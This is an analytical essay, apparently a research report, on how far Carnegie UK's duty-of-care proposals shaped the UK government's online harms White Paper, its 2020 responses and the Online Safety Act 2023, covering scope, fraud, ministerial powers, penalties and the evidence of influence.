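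The government moved much closer to Carnegie UK on method. Carnegie UK had complained in 2019 that ministers did not ask for a thorough risk assessment. Now every company would have to assess the risks of its service and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment would have to cover design, and the government's examples were features that let unknown adults contact children or let children stream live video. A company planning a significant change to its service would have to assess the risks again.

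Carnegie UK had wanted companies to send these assessments to Ofcom routinely. The government did not say that they must, but Ofcom could demand the assessments under its general power to require information. The codes of practice would cover systems, processes and governance, with separate codes only for subjects that needed them, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. Carnegie UK had made nearly the same two exceptions in its own draft bill.

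Carnegie UK again wrote in *Online Harms* (2020), published the same day, that the government's language "mirrors our work", this time citing the continuous assessment of risk in design and systems. It also welcomed "co-designation", a power for Ofcom to hand parts of the work to other bodies with specialist knowledge. Carnegie UK had argued for such cooperation, which it called "regulatory interlock".

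### Lawful content and the largest services

The government then limited the duty for adults. Most companies would be in Category 2 and would have to act against illegal content and protect any children likely to use their services. Only a small group of "high-risk, high-reach" services, in Category 1, would also have duties about content that is legal but harmful to adults. A service would be in Category 1 if it passed two thresholds, one for the size of its audience and one for what it lets users do, such as share posts widely or contact people anonymously.

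Ministers argued that lawful content is more likely to cause harm where posts spread quickly to many people, and that the limit would protect free expression and spare small firms. The limit was a clear move away from Carnegie UK, which had once used a similar argument for its own threshold of a million users and then abandoned it. Carnegie UK objected in December that the most abusive behaviour towards adults often happens on the smallest platforms. Under the government's plan, a forum with a few thousand adult members could encourage cruel but legal abuse of one of them without breaching the duty.

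Even Category 1 companies would have a weaker duty than Carnegie UK had proposed. They would have to assess the risks to adults, decide how to treat each priority category of harmful content, state this in their terms and conditions, and enforce those terms. Examples of these categories include material that promotes self-harm or eating disorders, and abuse that falls short of a crime. A network could therefore state that it allows posts praising starvation, leave them up and still comply with this part of the law. Carnegie UK's proposal would have required the company to do what was reasonably practicable to reduce the harm.

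The government therefore only partly answered Smith's question about the regulator's reach. Under paragraph 2.28, Category 1 companies must consider how their moderation and design choices affect users' safety, and paragraph 2.9 lists "recommendation procedures" among the systems for meeting the duty. This would give Ofcom some grounds to ask about ranking. The government did not explain what would happen if a company considered the effects on adults and changed nothing.

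### Fraud and harm to society

The clearest departure was on fraud. The White Paper had not ruled out action on individuals' losses, but paragraph 2.4 of the full response excludes all harm resulting from fraud. It also excludes harm from hacking and from breaches of intellectual property, data protection and consumer protection law. The government described this as "in line with" the White Paper, but acknowledged a few lines later that the White Paper had taken no definite position on fraud against individuals.

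Ministers said that other measures, including a review of online advertising, would deal with fraud more effectively. They added that covering fraud would have achieved little, because most advertising and fake websites were outside the proposed law's scope. That was partly because of their own decisions about what to cover. Their argument also does not apply to romance scams, in which one user deceives another through messages on a dating site, a type of service the law would cover. Carnegie UK had included fraud from its first proposals and called the exclusion "disappointing".

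The government also narrowed its treatment of disinformation (falsehoods spread deliberately) and misinformation (falsehoods spread by mistake). The White Paper had counted threats to "our way of life" among online harms. Under the full response, the duty covers false information only if it could cause significant physical or psychological harm to an individual, as claims against vaccination might.

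A false post about when polling stations close could stop thousands of people from voting without injuring anyone. It would fall outside the government's definition of harm, but Carnegie UK's heading of harms to justice and democracy would have covered it.

The government had civil society groups' concerns about free expression to consider, and it said that Ofcom should stay out of decisions about lawful domestic political opinion and campaigning. It offered other measures instead:

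- an expert working group on disinformation and misinformation;
- transparency reports and more work on media literacy;
- a power for Ofcom to inform the public, or require reports from companies, when false information seriously threatens public safety, public health or national security.

For elections, the government relied on its Defending Democracy programme. Carnegie UK thought such programmes and the other regulators were "underpowered". In evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in September 2021, Carnegie UK Trust (2021) still argued that the government had narrowed the project's scope.

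### Ministers' powers

Under the White Paper, ministers would have approved only the codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse. Under paragraph 4.8 of the full response, they could reject any draft code "for reasons relating to government policy" and specify the changes Ofcom must make. The Home Secretary could also order a review of the terrorism and child sexual abuse codes. Ministers would set the objectives for all the codes, subject to Parliament's approval. The codes would go before Parliament under a weaker procedure, in which they stand unless members object.

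The government said it needed these powers to preserve the purpose of the law and to bring in evidence from the police and other agencies. It limited the veto to the end of drafting and said it would publish its directions "where appropriate". Even so, Ofcom would remain "responsible and accountable" for codes that ministers had made it rewrite. These powers took the government further from Carnegie UK's position. Carnegie UK had opposed a ministerial role even in the two most serious codes, and its draft bill had Ofcom working at arm's length from both the executive and Parliament.

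Ministers would also choose the priority categories of harm and set the thresholds for Category 1, with advice from Ofcom that they could ignore. They would set out the priority categories in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act. In *Online harm reduction*, Carnegie UK had wanted Parliament to name the broad harms and the regulator to fill in the detail, so that politicians would not decide what speech was acceptable. It had also wanted the regulator to list the companies covered. The government kept part of that idea by having Ofcom apply the thresholds and publish the register of Category 1 services.

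Carnegie UK hardly objected on the day. It called the use of secondary legislation for codes and priority harms "a pragmatic way to build in flexibility", and did not mention the veto in its first reaction. It had promised a fuller analysis, and may have wanted to keep up the momentum after a long delay.

### Penalties and smaller changes

| | Carnegie UK in 2019 | White Paper | Full response | Direction |
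|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | No figure | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover | Towards, and further |
| Super-complaints | Proposed | Under consultation | Accepted, for systemic problems | Towards |
| Readers' comments on news sites | Outside | Inside the general definition | Outside | Towards |
| Search engines | Undecided | Inside | Inside | Neither |
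| One-to-one messages online | Outside | Inside, with no scanning | Inside, with scanning for child abuse possible | Away |
| Public reports on harm | Every company | Companies in scope | Category 1, unless ministers extend the rule | Away |

Under both plans, the maximum fine is whichever figure is higher. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £1 billion under the government's plan and £400 million under Carnegie UK's. The government based its limit on fines that Ofcom and the financial and competition regulators could already impose. In the most serious cases, Ofcom could also ask a court to order that a service be blocked in the UK.

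The scanning power reversed the White Paper's promise that companies would not have to scan private channels for illegal content. Ministers pointed out that 12 million of Facebook's 18.4 million reports of child sexual abuse in 2019 concerned content on private channels. Ofcom could require scanning only if it had evidence of a persistent problem, if no less intrusive measure would work, and if ministers agreed that sufficiently accurate tools existed.

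The White Paper had raised the possibility of making senior managers personally liable, perhaps even criminally, for a major breach of the duty of care. The government retreated from this idea after technology companies warned that it would make Britain less attractive to the industry. Ministers reserved only a power to introduce criminal penalties for managers who fail to answer Ofcom's requests for information fully, accurately and on time, and they could not use that power until at least two years after the new rules took effect.

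This was not a move towards Carnegie UK, or clearly a move away from it. In 2019 the foundation had been wary of prison for directors and had doubted that British penalties would have much effect on the directors of foreign companies, but it had suggested borrowing from the rules that make senior bankers personally answerable for their conduct.

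## What evidence links the government's decisions to Carnegie UK?

The evidence that Carnegie UK influenced the government is largely circumstantial. The timing is consistent with influence and much of the reasoning is the same, but ministers did not name Carnegie UK as a source in the White Paper. The clearest statements that ministers used its work come from Carnegie UK itself and from the University of Essex, where Woods is a professor.

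### Whom ministers cited

The White Paper does not mention Carnegie UK, Woods or Perrin in its main text, 84 footnotes or 39 boxes. When ministers took up a recommendation, they usually credited an official body. In paragraph 1.25 they wrote that the White Paper had "benefited greatly" from a report on disinformation by the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. In Box 14 they credited the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, with helping to shape the suggested contents of the codes.

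Ministers cited charities and think tanks mostly for facts. They took the number of counselling sessions about sexting (1,392 in a year, up 15%) from the children's charity NSPCC. They used research by 5Rights, which campaigns for children's digital rights, on the design features that keep children online. They cited the think tank Doteveryone's surveys of public attitudes, and also promised to pay it to research why companies are slow to adopt safer technology.

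Ministers' failure to mention Carnegie UK is weak evidence against its influence, because they did not mention the NSPCC's loud campaign for regulation of social networks either.

The committee that the government did thank is an unlikely source for the duty of care. It had called for a compulsory code of ethics, an independent regulator and legal liability for harmful content that users post. The government agreed about the regulator but decided not to rely on liability.

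For the design of the scheme, ministers pointed to existing laws and rules:

| Part of the scheme | Precedent that ministers named |
|---|---|
| "Reasonably practicable" as the test of effort | Health and safety law (5.7) |
| Attention to the riskiest companies first | Health and safety, financial services (5.5) |
| Freedom to depart from a code, with reasons | UK Corporate Governance Code, the Information Commissioner's data-sharing code (3.7) |
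| Regulator's duty to consider innovation | Data Protection Act 2018 (5.11) |
| Personal liability for senior managers | Financial services, tax evasion law (6.5) |
| Blocking of whole services | Age checks for pornography sites (6.5) |
| Local representative for foreign companies | EU data protection law (6.10) |
| Annual transparency reports | The government's own plans of May 2018 (3.14 to 3.16) |

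The government combined a statutory duty with the test of effort in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, extended protection to people who do not use the service, and preferred risk management to liability for individual posts. Carnegie UK had argued for all of this, and these choices are harder to explain without its influence than the use of health and safety law as a model. That law was Carnegie UK's main model, but it is only one precedent among several, and an official looking for a way to regulate very different businesses could have thought of it unaided.

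Carnegie UK and the government shared the idea of precaution. In paragraph 7.48, however, ministers attributed the precautionary approach to protecting children to the Chief Medical Officers of England, Wales and Scotland.

### Traces in the responses of 2020

The government's replies to the consultation make it hard to trace any one organisation's influence. Of the 2,439 responses, 84% came from the public. The initial response's profile of respondents names only the organisers of three mass campaigns: Samaritans, Open Rights Group and the press standards group Hacked Off. Officials and ministers also held 100 meetings in 12 weeks. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 12th February 2020* (2020), ministers told Parliament that the initial response reflected the views of "a diverse range of stakeholders", and listed them by type. Ministers again credited no outside body with the duty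 of care in their foreword to the full response.

Some changes can be compared with what Carnegie UK had asked for, such as the decision not to have a separate code for each type of content. But the initial response reports that "several respondents" had warned of confusion, duplication and too much removal of content. Ministers cited the "unreasonable regulatory burden" on companies as their reason. Carnegie UK's own argument, that companies would have to classify content before they knew which rules applied, does not appear there. Carnegie UK was probably one of several respondents who objected to separate codes, and the concern about the burden on companies may have influenced ministers more than its argument did.

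Risk assessment is a better candidate for direct influence. Paragraph 7.3 of the White Paper required each company to "build an understanding of the risk" of its service. Carnegie UK complained in the summer of 2019 that this fell short of a thorough assessment. In February 2020, the initial response described completing "an assessment of the risk" as each company's "primary responsibility". This order of events is what one would expect if Carnegie UK had persuaded officials.

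However, officials presented the new wording as a summary of the White Paper, so they did not admit to changing anything. They also had another model available, since data protection law already required companies to assess the impact of some projects.

Ministers chose Ofcom as the regulator, although 62% of those who answered the question about the regulator on the consultation's online form wanted a new body. Only 38% of those using the form answered that question. Among existing bodies, Ofcom had the most support, especially from organisations. Arguments from organisations such as Carnegie UK may therefore have mattered more than the number of responses for each option, but ministers had already called Ofcom a strong candidate before the consultation began.

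### Dates and contacts

Carnegie UK's full reference paper of April 2019 came out too late to shape the White Paper. The White Paper's printing code is dated March 2019, and one of its figures comes from a live database that officials consulted on 21 March. Any influence on the White Paper must have come from Carnegie UK's 2018 posts, its revised proposal of January 2019, or conversations.

One of the closest matches between the two texts is the protection of people who do not use a service. Carnegie UK's 2018 posts covered only users, and it added non-users in 2019, so officials had at most about three months to take the idea from a published paper. They may have heard it earlier in a meeting. They may also have thought of it themselves, because their own list of harms included revenge pornography, whose victims are an obvious example of non-users who need protection.

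Woods and Perrin began publishing their 2018 posts more than a year before the White Paper, which left much more time for the posts to influence it. Perrin also put the case in *The Guardian* on 21 May 2018, the day after ministers announced that they would legislate. The University of Essex's *Tackling online harms* reports that *The Daily Telegraph* based its "Duty of Care" campaign on Woods and Perrin's work in 2018, and that the Labour Party adopted their recommendations a year later. If so, the proposal also reached Conservative ministers indirectly, through a sympathetic newspaper and the opposition.

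Perrin had also advised Tony Blair when Blair was prime minister, so he would have known how to put an idea to officials. This makes private influence plausible but does not show that it happened.

The public record of contacts is much fuller after the White Paper than before it. Carnegie UK's *Online Harms And A Statutory Duty Of Care (archive)* lists 24 articles, interviews and hearings to which its work contributed, only two of them dated 2018. The list omits seminars and private meetings, but it suggests that much of the publicity followed the government's decision.

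Carnegie UK widened its proposal after the ministers' announcement of May 2018, so some of the resemblance in scope between the two plans also comes from the government's influence on Carnegie UK.

### Other possible sources

The words "duty of care" were already in the government's 2017 consultation survey. Even earlier, the preamble to the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 said that countries could require hosting companies to apply "duties of care" to detect and prevent certain illegal activities.

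In September 2018 the European Commission proposed duties of care in a law against terrorist content. In Box 22 of the White Paper, ministers acknowledged "similarities" between that proposal and their own plans. The Commission is more likely to have taken its wording from the existing EU Directive than from Carnegie UK's posts, so its proposal is an alternative explanation for the government's choice of words. It explains little else, because it concerned the removal of one type of illegal content, whereas the White Paper covered lawful harms and asked companies to manage risk across a whole service.

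Two parliamentary committees recommended a duty of care shortly before the White Paper. In January 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a duty towards users under 18, extending to some vulnerable adults. In March the House of Lords Communications Committee recommended a broader duty on services that host and curate public content, with Ofcom enforcing it.

Both recommendations came about a year after Woods and Perrin's first posts. The Lords version is so close to theirs that it probably came from Carnegie UK, and if so, the committee helped spread Carnegie UK's influence. But the Lords report appeared in the same month as the date in the White Paper's printing code, so it could have strengthened ministers' confidence in the plan but came too late to have given them the design.

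The NSPCC, a well-known children's charity, is a more serious rival to Carnegie UK as an influence on the government. It wanted a regulator and a duty of care towards children, and it concentrated on grooming and sexual abuse. The White Paper's longest list of expectations, with 13 items, covers child sexual exploitation and abuse. The NSPCC is a more plausible explanation for that emphasis than Carnegie UK, whose proposal was about harm to users in general. The police and the Home Office also had their own reasons to press for action on child abuse.

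The two organisations later became allies. According to the University of Essex, Woods worked with the NSPCC and women's charities to secure a requirement that Ofcom publish guidance on women and girls. It is therefore harder to separate their influence on the final law than on the White Paper.

### Acknowledgements and honours

Carnegie UK's claims became stronger over time. In February 2020 it said that the government's announcement "mirrors" its thinking, a claim of resemblance. Woods and Perrin wrote in their 2021 chapter, *Obliging Platforms to Accept a Duty of Care*, that the model "underpinned" the White Paper's approach. Carnegie UK later said that the government "took up this approach" in 2019.

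The University of Essex traces the duty of care to notes that Woods and Perrin made on the back of a sandwich packet, and credits their posts with changing "the entire conversation around internet safety". Its account leaves out the government's 2017 survey.

Woods and Perrin know better than almost anyone whom they met and what was said, but they and their institutions benefit from the credit. British universities receive some of their public funding for showing that their research has had an effect outside academia.

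Praise from politicians is more independent evidence. On 6 September 2023, as the bill finished its passage through the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones thanked Perrin, Walsh and Woods for "having the vision five years ago" of what a duty of care could be. The University of Essex reprints this tribute. It also quotes an unnamed speaker in the Lords who called Woods's contribution "key to the initial development of the duty of care approach".

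Clement-Jones had worked alongside Carnegie UK's team, so he was well placed to judge its help with the bill. But he was not a minister in 2019, so his tribute is better evidence about Parliament in 2023 than about how officials wrote the White Paper.

Woods and Perrin received OBEs, a British honour for public service, in the delayed Birthday Honours of October 2020. Carnegie UK says that both were honoured for their work on online harms. The timing, between the two government responses, suggests that the state valued their contribution while it was still developing the policy, but the honours do not show which decisions they changed.

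### What became of the general duty

The full response still described a single duty of care, with different expectations for illegal content, content harmful to children and lawful content harmful to adults. The draft Online Safety Bill of May 2021 turned these expectations into separate duties, and the Online Safety Act 2023 kept that structure.

The Act keeps the phrase "duties of care" as a heading. The heading covers duties to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, to do the same for content harmful to children, to handle complaints, to keep records, and to consider free expression and privacy. No provision simply requires a company to take reasonable care of its users. In late 2022 the government also dropped the proposed duties on lawful content harmful to adults. The largest services must instead enforce their own terms and give adults tools to control what they see.

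When the Act became law, Carnegie UK said its own approach "remains at the core" of it. The claim is fair for the independent regulator and the compulsory risk assessments. Section 1 also states that services should be "safe by design", and section 10 requires proportionate measures in how a service is designed or run. But section 10 also requires notice and takedown, meaning systems to take down illegal content swiftly once a company knows about it.

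For the video service that leads teenagers from dieting clips to praise of starvation, Carnegie UK's model would start with the ranking system. The Act also requires the company to consider its algorithms when it assesses risks to children, but the duty to protect them applies to defined categories of content, including material that promotes eating disorders. The company must therefore also decide which clips belong in that category. Carnegie UK had objected when the White Paper's codes classified content in this way.

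The codes also matter more than they did in 2019, when Wright told MPs that companies would have no duty to comply with them. Under the Act, a company that takes the measures recommended in Ofcom's codes counts as having complied with the matching duty. The company must still assess its own risks, but it has less reason to act on a hazard the codes do not cover.

Carnegie UK had more success with particular changes to the bill than with the general duty. Carnegie UK says it worked with one coalition to win "vital changes" on fraud, which the government had excluded in 2020 but the Act covers. With another coalition it wrote a code of practice on violence against women and girls, but the Act requires only guidance from Ofcom. The University of Essex also credits Woods with helping to extend the extra duties on large services to small but risky ones, such as suicide forums. Many people contributed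 to these successes, and in a 2023 Carnegie UK statement Perrin himself credited a coalition of more than 50 organisations.

The University of Essex is inconsistent about the Act in an account written after July 2025. It states that the Act "essentially brings Professor Woods' duty of care concept into reality", but then that more laws are needed to realise her original vision. The second statement fits the text of the Act better. The university's example of the Act in use is the jailing of Tyler Webb in July 2025 for encouraging a woman to take her own life. Webb was prosecuted as an individual for a crime, which would have been possible under a law that placed no duty of care on companies.
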